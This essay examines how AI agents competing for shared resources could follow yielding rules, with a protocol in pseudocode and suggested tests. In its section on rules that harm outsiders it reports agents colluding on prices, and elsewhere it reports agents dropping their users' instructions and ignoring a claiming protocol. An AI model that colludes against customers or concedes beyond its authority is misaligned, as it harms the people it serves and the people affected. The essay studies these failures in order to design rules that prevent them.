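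Either rule could encourage people to book appointments just to make money from them. Under the liability rule in the example, Ana gains $20 if Ben displaces her, so her assistant has a reason to book the times that urgent patients are most likely to want.

Payment also favours the rich. As Calabresi and Melamed point out, what people are willing to pay depends on how much money they have. If Ben has only $15 to spare, he can't displace Ana however much his tooth hurts. The initial right is itself worth money, so a first-come rule with payments would transfer wealth from people with slow assistants to people with fast ones. This may be acceptable when two companies compete for computing time, but a society that wants everyone to have basic medical care has a reason to forbid the sale of appointments.

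### When the same people always lose

A rule based on a trait that never changes can be easy to observe and hard to fake. Suppose agents from one developer always go ahead and agents from another always yield. With the Hawk-Dove payoffs from earlier (V = 4 and C = 10), they never fight, and their payoffs average 2, the same as under arrival order. But the first developer's agents get 4 every time and the second's get nothing.

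The second group would be better off without any rule, since each agent would then average 1.2. But, as with arrival order, no agent can gain by breaking the rule on its own.

The philosopher Cailin O'Connor has studied how conventions like this arise in human societies. In *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (2022), she describes a game in which two people divide 10 units by each demanding 3, 5 or 7. If their demands total more than 10, neither gets anything. In a population without groups, people who imitate successful behaviour usually all end up demanding 5.

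The result can change if each person has a visible label, such as green or yellow, even when the label means nothing. People can then treat the two colours differently, and two unequal patterns become stable. In one, greens demand 7 from yellows, and yellows demand 3 from greens. In the other, yellows demand 7 and greens demand 3. In the first pattern, a yellow who asks for 5 when a green demands 7 gets nothing, so continuing to accept 3 is rational.

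How often this happens depends on the model. In one early model that O'Connor reviews, the two groups most often settled on equal shares. But *Inequity and Inequality in the Emergence of Conventions* (Cochran and O'Connor, 2019) found that in simple models, unequal rewards for equal contributions were much more likely to emerge than equal rewards.

An early advantage can also become permanent. A group that loses little when bargaining fails can more easily hold out. In one of O'Connor's models, a group that gets more in one round has a better fallback in later rounds, and one group always ended up persistently ahead.

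Small groups face a further disadvantage, because they meet the large group more often than it meets them and so learn to accommodate it sooner. If 90% of agents come from one developer and agents meet at random, everyone else's agents meet them in about 90% of encounters, while they meet outsiders in only 10%. (The effect can favour the small group if bold demands are the safer bet.)

Arrival order can become a group rule of this kind without anyone intending it. If paid assistants respond in a tenth of a second and free ones take two seconds, the paid ones will nearly always be first to claim a cancelled appointment.

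### Can a rule avoid this?

One remedy is to make group labels less informative. *Fairness and Signaling in Bargaining Games* (Popa-Wyatt, Mühlenbernd and colleagues, 2025) modelled two groups, one with more bargaining power. When labels identified the groups perfectly, the stronger group got the larger share in more than 70% of runs. When labels were unreliable, equal shares usually became the most likely result. Letting members of the weaker group adopt the stronger group's label also made equal shares much more common.

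A marketplace could similarly hide each agent's developer and service plan from the others. But this remedy works in a bargaining game because the two sides can divide the prize equally, whereas Ana and Ben can't split an appointment. If a marketplace hides the label that agents used to decide who should yield, they will start to clash again unless it provides another role that changes between encounters, such as a number from a draw.

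There can also be a good reason to base a rule on a lasting trait. Someone who uses a wheelchair may have lifelong priority over turning cars, and drivers can accept this because they might need the same protection one day. It is hard to think of a similar reason why people should yield because their assistant comes from a particular developer. Where a rule based on a lasting trait is hard to avoid, the group it favors could compensate the other. In the Hawk-Dove example, the two groups would end up equal if the agents that went ahead handed over 2 of the 4 they gained.

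O'Connor expects unfair conventions to be hard to remove, because many people have to change their behaviour together before anyone benefits, and to recur even after they are removed. Developers can change the rule for every copy of an agent in one update, but someone has to notice the problem first. In Anthropic's Project Deal, most people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage.

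### Agents that always yield

A developer might try to avoid these difficulties by making an agent yield to everyone. Such an agent would rarely cause a collision, but anyone who learned that it always yields could take advantage of it by refusing to yield.

Researchers have made this argument about driverless cars. In a 2016 study that UC Santa Cruz summarised, Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to argue that pedestrians will be able to act with impunity because the cars avoid risk by design. Soni and Fox call the result the Freezing Robot Problem, in which pedestrians learn they can step out at any time and the car makes little or no progress.

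Their remedy is to give the car a small chance of not yielding, so that pedestrians can't be certain it will. They tested this with 27 people, who each crossed the path of a real vehicle 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and an experimenter on board could stop it. The pedestrians had to take small, slow steps. When the two were on course to collide, the vehicle's software chose between full and half speed every half-second.

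Pedestrians went first in 57% of these conflicts and the vehicle in 43%. These figures don't show how people would behave on a street, because the experimenter kept moving the vehicle's starting point to make the contests close. Soni and Fox also didn't compare their vehicle with one that always yielded, so they didn't measure how much exploitation their method prevents.

The pedestrians' behaviour suggests that they relied on the safeguards. They acted as if a collision or near miss were only as bad as a three-second delay, whereas the vehicle's software assumed 100 seconds. The experimenter had to make three emergency stops. The participants involved said they had deliberately tested the experimenter and would have been less aggressive without this protection.

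Waymo has made its driverless taxis less deferential. Chris Ludwick, one of its managers, told The Wall Street Journal that overly passive cars are disruptive, and that making them "confidently assertive" was necessary for the service to grow in San Francisco. Another manager, David Margines, argued in SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) that assertive drivers are more predictable. He also said the change had made the cars safer, though SFist had not seen the company's data. But cars can also be too assertive. WHRO (2025) reported that some of Waymo's had changed lanes abruptly and made illegal U-turns.

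A driver can't enforce right of way by hitting a pedestrian, but software agents have safer ways to enforce priority. For example, a booking system can refuse a request from an assistant that should wait. An agent that follows a role-based rule is also harder to exploit than one that always yields, because a rival gains nothing by trying to go first when the agent has priority.

### Rules that suit the agents but harm other people

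Agents can also agree on a rule that benefits them all at someone else's expense. In one Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents competed to sell goods. Each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. In the standard version of this game, known as Bertrand competition, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to what they paid.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude in the first round. One warned that a price war would destroy everyone's profits and offered to coordinate "who covers which niches". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

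Dividing up niches is a yielding rule, because each seller stays out of the others' niches. It could pass all three tests for the sellers. They can see who sells what on a public listings board, they can't easily hide a breach, and each might accept the arrangement before knowing which niche it would get. But customers would pay more and have no say in the arrangement.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion. Matching prices alone wouldn't prove it, since fierce competition also brings prices together, but competition would push them down to near 10. Anthropic doesn't report how far above 10 they were. If the agents did keep prices high this way, banning private messages between them would not be enough to protect customers.

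The people who lose out may be the agents' own users, as when agents gave up their users' instructions after losing a contest, or they may be people with no agent involved. For example, Ana's and Ben's assistants could agree to book two dentist appointments each every week and trade them as needed. Ana and Ben would always see the dentist promptly, but other patients would find no appointments left.

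## How could a yielding rule for AI agents be written and tested?

A yielding rule needs a standard, such as arrival order, for deciding which agent yields. It also has to cover what each agent does next and what happens when something goes wrong. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, called such a rule a social law. Designers fix its restrictions in advance, and each programmer obeys them and relies on the others to do the same. A social law is useful if every agent can still reach its goals, whichever permitted actions the others take.

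Shoham and Tennenholtz use the example of robots moving on a grid of n rows and n columns. Under their first law, every robot follows the same winding route through all the cells. The robots never collide, but on a 100-by-100 grid one may need nearly 10,000 steps to reach a nearby cell. The second law makes the main lanes one-way and lets the first robot to reach a junction go first. If two arrive together, the one moving along a column has priority. On a large grid with few robots, a trip then takes at most about 2n steps longer than on an empty grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz warn that simply giving way to robots from the right quickly leads to deadlocks.

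Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, add that a useful law should restrict agents as little as possible, so that they can adapt when their abilities or goals change. The winding route restricts agents far more than necessary.

### Building the rule

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParallACT, a set of 155 programming tasks in which two agents receive separate requests that affect the same code. In the paper's introductory example, agent A's user wants a program to ignore capitalization when it sorts names, and agent B's user wants it to be able to sort in reverse. Both agents have to change the same line of the same file.

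The rule first has to define when it applies. If it covered the whole repository, agents with unrelated tasks would have to wait for each other, so here it covers one file at a time. *ATM* (2026) describes a finer check, which decides before anyone writes whether agents can edit different parts of a file at the same time. Changes to different files can still conflict under a per-file rule, so somebody still has to test the combined program.

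For the role test, the repository's server keeps a log and numbers claims in the order it receives them. The agent whose claim has the lower number goes first. Both agents can read the numbers, but neither can change them.

Each claim also names the agent's principal and describes the planned change, because agents coordinate better when they know each other's goals. When Mediratta and colleagues gave each agent the other's request and a way to send messages, the agents gave one of them ownership of the disputed code in 85% of conversations about directly conflicting tasks. Conflicts fell from 67% of runs to 18%. Runs in which the agents named an owner succeeded 61% of the time, versus 29% for other runs, though agents may also find it easier to name an owner when the task is easy.

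The first agent has to start soon, keep to the change it announced and close its claim when it finishes. The second has to leave the file alone until then, reread it before editing and preserve the first agent's change. Agents often neglect that last duty. When ParallACT's agents worked one after the other on directly conflicting tasks, the second overwrote the first's work in 23% of handovers. Showing the second agent the history of edits made overwriting more common, apparently because the agent mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at its own task.

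An agent that can't tell which role it has must not write. This default can leave both sides waiting, as the rules for doubt at sea showed, so the rule also needs a way to end the wait.

Before either agent edits, each tells the other which role it thinks it has and which claim numbers it is relying on. This exposes most disagreements while they are still harmless. The rule forbids editing until this exchange is over, because an agent might otherwise read the other's message too late. In ParallACT, agents never read about a third of the messages they received, and they read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit.

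If the two answers are incompatible, both agents reload the log and try again. If that fails, the server picks a random order. Agents could draw their own random numbers, as ICE devices do, but they might choose poorly or cheat.

A deadline on each claim prevents a crashed agent from blocking a file forever and gives the second agent a legitimate way to proceed. In *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026), coding agents could claim files under an advisory protocol, and they typically departed from it when a teammate stalled. Deadlines also create a risk, because a slow agent may resume after its claim has expired and overwrite its successor's work. *Claim Plane* (2026) addresses this with a fencing token, a number that rises with each new claim, so that the system can reject a write that carries an old number.

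Finally, the rule limits what an agent may give up. Only the user may decide to drop or change the request, which the agents that held a contest between programming languages ignored. An agent may wait, but because waiting takes the user's time, each principal sets a maximum wait. If an agent would exceed it, or if the two changes can't both stand, a person has to decide. This step is also needed because, as Janz and colleagues point out, no set of rules foresees every situation.

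### The rule in pseudocode

```
to edit file F:
    claim F in the log: my principal, my planned change
    if the log shows no other open claim on F:
        edit F, close my claim, stop

    my role = FIRST if my claim number is lower,
              SECOND if it is higher, UNSURE if I can't tell
    exchange roles and claim numbers with the other agent
        (no answer within 2 minutes counts as UNSURE)
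    if the answers are not one FIRST and one SECOND:
        both reload the log and exchange again
    if they still don't fit:
        the server draws an order and tells both agents

    if FIRST:
        start within 5 minutes and finish within 30
        make only the change I announced, then close my claim
        if my claim expires, stop writing and claim F again
    if SECOND:
        leave F alone and do other work
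        when the other claim closes or expires:
            reload F, make my change without undoing the other
            close my claim

    at any point, stop and ask my principal if
        I would have to wait longer than my principal allows, or
        the two changes can't both stand
```

The time limits are only examples. A developer would set them from how long such edits usually take.

In a normal encounter, A's claim is number 17 and B's is number 18. A reports that it is first and B reports that it is second. A changes the sorting line to ignore capitals and closes its claim after 12 minutes. B reloads the file, finds the new line and adds an option for reverse order, so both users get what they asked for.

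**Both claim priority.** B claimed the same file an hour earlier, as number 12, and has since closed that claim. Its current number is 18, but it mistakenly uses 12 and reports that it is first, with 12 against A's 17. A also reports that it is first, with 17 against 18. Because the answers conflict, both reload the log. B sees that claim 12 is closed and corrects its answer to "second, 18", and A goes ahead. Without the exchange, both would have edited the line.

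**Both wait.** A has the lower number, but B has mentioned an impatient customer, so A defers and reports that it is second. B correctly reports that it is second too. Reloading the log doesn't help, because A never misread it. The server then draws an order, which puts A first. If A still doesn't start, its claim expires after five minutes and B goes ahead. Some runs in ParallACT failed in a similar way, because each agent left it to the other to merge their work.

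### How much does the exchange gain?

Suppose that each agent misreads its role in 5% of encounters, independently of the other. Under the earlier error model, 4.75% of encounters then end in a collision and another 4.75% in a deadlock. Now suppose that the exchange catches 95% of these disagreements, and that reloading the log or drawing an order settles every one it catches. The share of encounters that still end in a collision is

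0.05 × 4.75% ≈ 0.24%

In 10,000 encounters, that means about 24 collisions instead of 475, with the same reduction in deadlocks. In the harsher version of the file example, where a deadlock is worth 0, each agent's average payoff rises from 1.67 to 1.98, and the maximum under the rule is 2. The exchange is therefore worthwhile unless it lowers each agent's payoff by more than 0.32, or 8% of the value of getting its edit in.

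The 5% and the 95% are invented, and the result depends heavily on some of the other assumptions:

| Assumption | Collisions without the exchange | Collisions with it |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.75% | 0.24% |
| The exchange catches only half of the disagreements | 4.75% | 2.4% |
| Only second agents misread their role, in 10% of encounters | 10% | 0.5% |
| A second agent that knows its role goes ahead anyway 1% of the time | 5.7% | 1.2% |

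In the last case, the exchange works as well as before, but it can't stop an agent that understands its duty and ignores it. Even a 1% rate of disobedience causes about four times as many collisions as the misread roles the exchange misses. Once agents confirm their roles, having the server refuse unauthorised writes will probably help a developer more than improving the exchange further.

The exchange also misses the 0.25% of encounters in which both agents misread their roles, because their answers are consistent with each other. These swaps don't damage the file, though.

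### How to test it

ParallACT would make a good starting point, because its results show what a yielding rule could achieve. These are the rates at which Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests:

| Arrangement | Directly conflicting tasks | Tasks that share an interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent receives both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent works after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Both work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
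| Both work at once and know that there is another agent | 26% | 60% |
| Both work at once and can send messages | 20% | 63% |

A yielding rule makes agents work one after the other, so about 54% and 77% are reasonable targets. Most failures of the single agent came from its programming, which no yielding rule would improve. Taking turns used about as many tokens as working at the same time, although the second agent has to wait. Giving each agent a second turn cost much more without a significant improvement.

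Researchers should run every pair of tasks in both orders. If the same agent yields no matter which one claimed the file first, it is following a habit instead of the rule. The order can also affect whether the tasks succeed. Average success on directly conflicting tasks fell from 60% to 46% when the second request went first, across the six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools that Mediratta and colleagues tested.

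The tests should first pair copies of the same model, then pair different models on the same tasks. Comparisons drawn from real repositories can mislead. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* reports a sample in which 41.7% of pairs of pull requests from different coding agents conflicted, against 19.8% of pairs from the same agent. Among repositories with both kinds of pair, the gap was smaller, at 43.3% against 28.3%, and could be due to chance. Giving the two agents differently worded prompts would also show whether the rule works only when both read exactly the same text.

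Researchers could test how well the rule works with poor evidence by delaying the log for one agent, giving the agents clocks that disagree, or leaving old claims in view. They should make these problems worse gradually, because a rule that works with a one-second delay may fail with a ten-second one. They should also add unrelated conversation between the exchange and the edit. In the *Echoing* experiments, agents typically dropped their roles late in a negotiation, so a test that lets them edit immediately could miss this failure.

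Another set of tests would use scripted partners that are slow, crash halfway or never answer, to show whether the deadlines are too short. A partner that is slow but still working should keep its turn, while one that has crashed should lose it quickly.

Removing one part of the rule at a time would show which parts matter. Cho and Lee did something like this with two Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents building a financial ledger, and had the same model score the results from 0 to 1. The full system, with a shared workspace, instructions and tools for claiming files, averaged 0.67. Without the claiming tools, the average was 0.59, though there were too few runs to rule out chance. Agents that worked in separate copies of the files, which a program merged afterwards, scored 0.46, while a single agent scored 0.54.

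The results should list collisions and deadlocks separately, since making agents bolder can replace deadlocks with collisions without reducing the total. They should also list swapped roles, waiting times and concessions that exceeded the agent's authority. The test should check the agents' combined work as well as each agent's own. In 58% of ParallACT's failures on directly conflicting tasks with both agents working at once, each agent's code passed its own tests but no way of merging the two passed both sets.

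Measuring how often rare failures happen takes many runs. If 1,250 encounters passed without a collision, that would show only that the true collision rate is probably below 0.24%. Twenty episodes without a failure, as in some of the DPBench tests, are too few to distinguish an excellent rule from a mediocre one.

### Can agents follow a convention written in plain language?

The best evidence so far comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The highest possible score is 25. Human players often agree beforehand on conventions for what hints mean. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues gave coding agents a written description of one set of these conventions. Each agent had up to two hours to write and refine a program that plays the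 game, and the program then played without further help from the model.

The researchers paired these programs with a bot that follows the same conventions and that the agents had never played with. They also paired programs that separate runs of the same model had written. These are the average scores:

| Model | With the bot: no conventions given | With the bot: conventions given | With each other: no conventions given | With each other: conventions given |
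|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.9 | 20.3 | 19.5 | 20.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.1 | 20.0 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.4 | 18.5 | 18.7 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.4 | 18.2 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.0 | 12.8 | 15.6 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.1 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.8 | 1.3 | 13.2 | 0.9 |

The bot scores about 21 with a copy of itself, and the two best models scored nearly as well with it. Agents trained by earlier methods without these conventions scored less than 6 with it. A written convention can therefore help a capable agent coordinate with an unfamiliar one.

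The three weakest models did worse with one another once they had the conventions, probably because they implemented the conventions badly. On a quiz about the conventions, four strong models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling them but only 42% to 75% for applying them to example situations. A developer should therefore test an agent on example encounters before relying on it to follow a yielding rule.

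A convention mainly helps with partners that use it. The conventions made much less difference with bots trained on records of human games. Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 19.3 to 18.2, while GPT-6 Astra's rose from 17.0 to 17.9.

Hanabi is also an easier case than yielding, because the players share one score and nobody loses by following the convention. But a developer could still copy the method. A coding agent would turn the written rule into a program, and the developer would test the program on thousands of encounters, then use it to decide which agent goes first. The language model would not have to interpret the rule again in every encounter.

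One program in the study contains a yielding rule that the researchers had not asked for. GPT-6 Astra wrote it for a simulated kitchen where two cooks can block each other's way. The rule combines a role test, a tie-break and a deadline. A cook with a finished dish goes ahead of one with a raw ingredient, who goes ahead of one with an empty plate. If the cooks have equal priority, the one who started in a designated position yields. If the standoff lasts more than three steps, a cook running the program yields regardless of priority, for a period that varies slightly at random. If both cooks run the program, they might both yield when the deadline passes, but the random variation can bring them back at different times.

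### What about agents that ignore the rule?

Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that every agent obeys the law, and left open how vulnerable a society would be to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) later added that if different people design the agents, some of them might find a law irrational to follow.

If 10% of the agents in a repository always go ahead, an agent that follows the rule and insists on going whenever it is first will collide with them in 5% of its encounters, about twenty times the 0.24% above. It could avoid these collisions by giving way to any agent that is clearly going to break the rule, as a car with a green light should stop for one that runs the red. But if it always gave way and the other agent faced no penalty, agents would benefit from breaking the rule.

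A server can enforce a yielding rule by rejecting any write without a current claim. Cho and Lee's system refuses a second claim on the same file, but an agent can still write without a claim, and the system only logs that it did. *Claim Plane* combines claims with operating system locks, which are harder to bypass. Where no server controls the resource, as when two companies' agents meet in a marketplace, the rule needs a penalty large enough to matter to the agents' principals.

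### Who is behind a claim?

Penalties work only if somebody can tell whose agent broke the rule. A principal could also use false identities to cheat while obeying every step, by entering many agents for the same file, as it could in a random draw. The server could allow each principal one open claim per file, but it would have to know which agents belong to the same principal.

Signed records solve part of this problem. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a tool called grite that stores coding agents' claims and other actions in a signed log inside the repository, without a central server. Sharing this log reduced the proportion of work that repeated a teammate's task from 78% to 0%. The log also revealed problems that pull requests can hide, such as agents that kept failing to get a lock.

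A signature shows that the holder of a cryptographic key made an entry and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show who holds the key, and anyone can create more keys. To link an agent to a principal, the repository could accept only keys that a registered account holder has signed, and count claims by account. This resembles the payment protocol in which a user signs the shopping agent's limits in advance. A company could still open several accounts under different names, so valuable resources would require checks on the account holders too.

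The log can record whom an agent acts for without revealing which model it runs, so identifying agents doesn't have to reintroduce the group labels that can lead to unfair conventions.

### Would good judgement or a coordinator do better?

Arrival order sometimes gives the wrong agent priority, and agents may be able to recognize when it does. In a demonstration in *MPAC* (2026), one agent planned to fix a security flaw and another, working for someone else, planned to clean up duplicated code in the same files. In separate calls with no priority rule in the prompts, Claude concluded both times that the security fix should go first. If the cleanup agent had claimed the files first, strict arrival order would have delayed the fix.

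This was an easy case, however, and both agents ran on Claude. Agents may not agree when two tasks are about equally urgent, or when an agent gains by exaggerating. ParallACT also suggests that conversation alone helps little. Messages raised Claude Opus 4.8's success on directly conflicting tasks only from 16% to 20%, a difference that may be due to chance.

The rule can allow for judgement by letting agents swap roles if both agree. The security agent could then ask to go first, and the log's order would stand if the other agent refused. An overly deferential agent might agree too often, so its principal should limit how many times it can give up its turn.

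A central coordinator that sees both requests could do better still. In ParallACT, a single agent with both requests succeeded somewhat more often than two agents taking turns. But somebody has to collect all the requests first. Shoham and Tennenholtz argued that one programmer is unlikely to control every agent, and that pleas from agents in conflict might overwhelm a central arbiter. They accepted coordinators and negotiation, but wanted laws that would leave fewer conflicts for either to handle.

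Mediratta and colleagues object that taking turns is also impractical at scale, because with hundreds of agents each would have to wait for all the others. Applying the rule to each file separately reduces this problem, since agents wait only for others that need the same file. Popular files could still have long queues.

The rule above depends on a small central service, the log, which only numbers claims, tracks deadlines and occasionally draws lots to set an order, so it doesn't need to understand anyone's task. If the log fails, every agent stops writing because it can't tell what its role is, much as Waymo's cars stopped in the street when the traffic lights went out. The repository therefore needs a backup log, or a person who can assign turns until the log works again.
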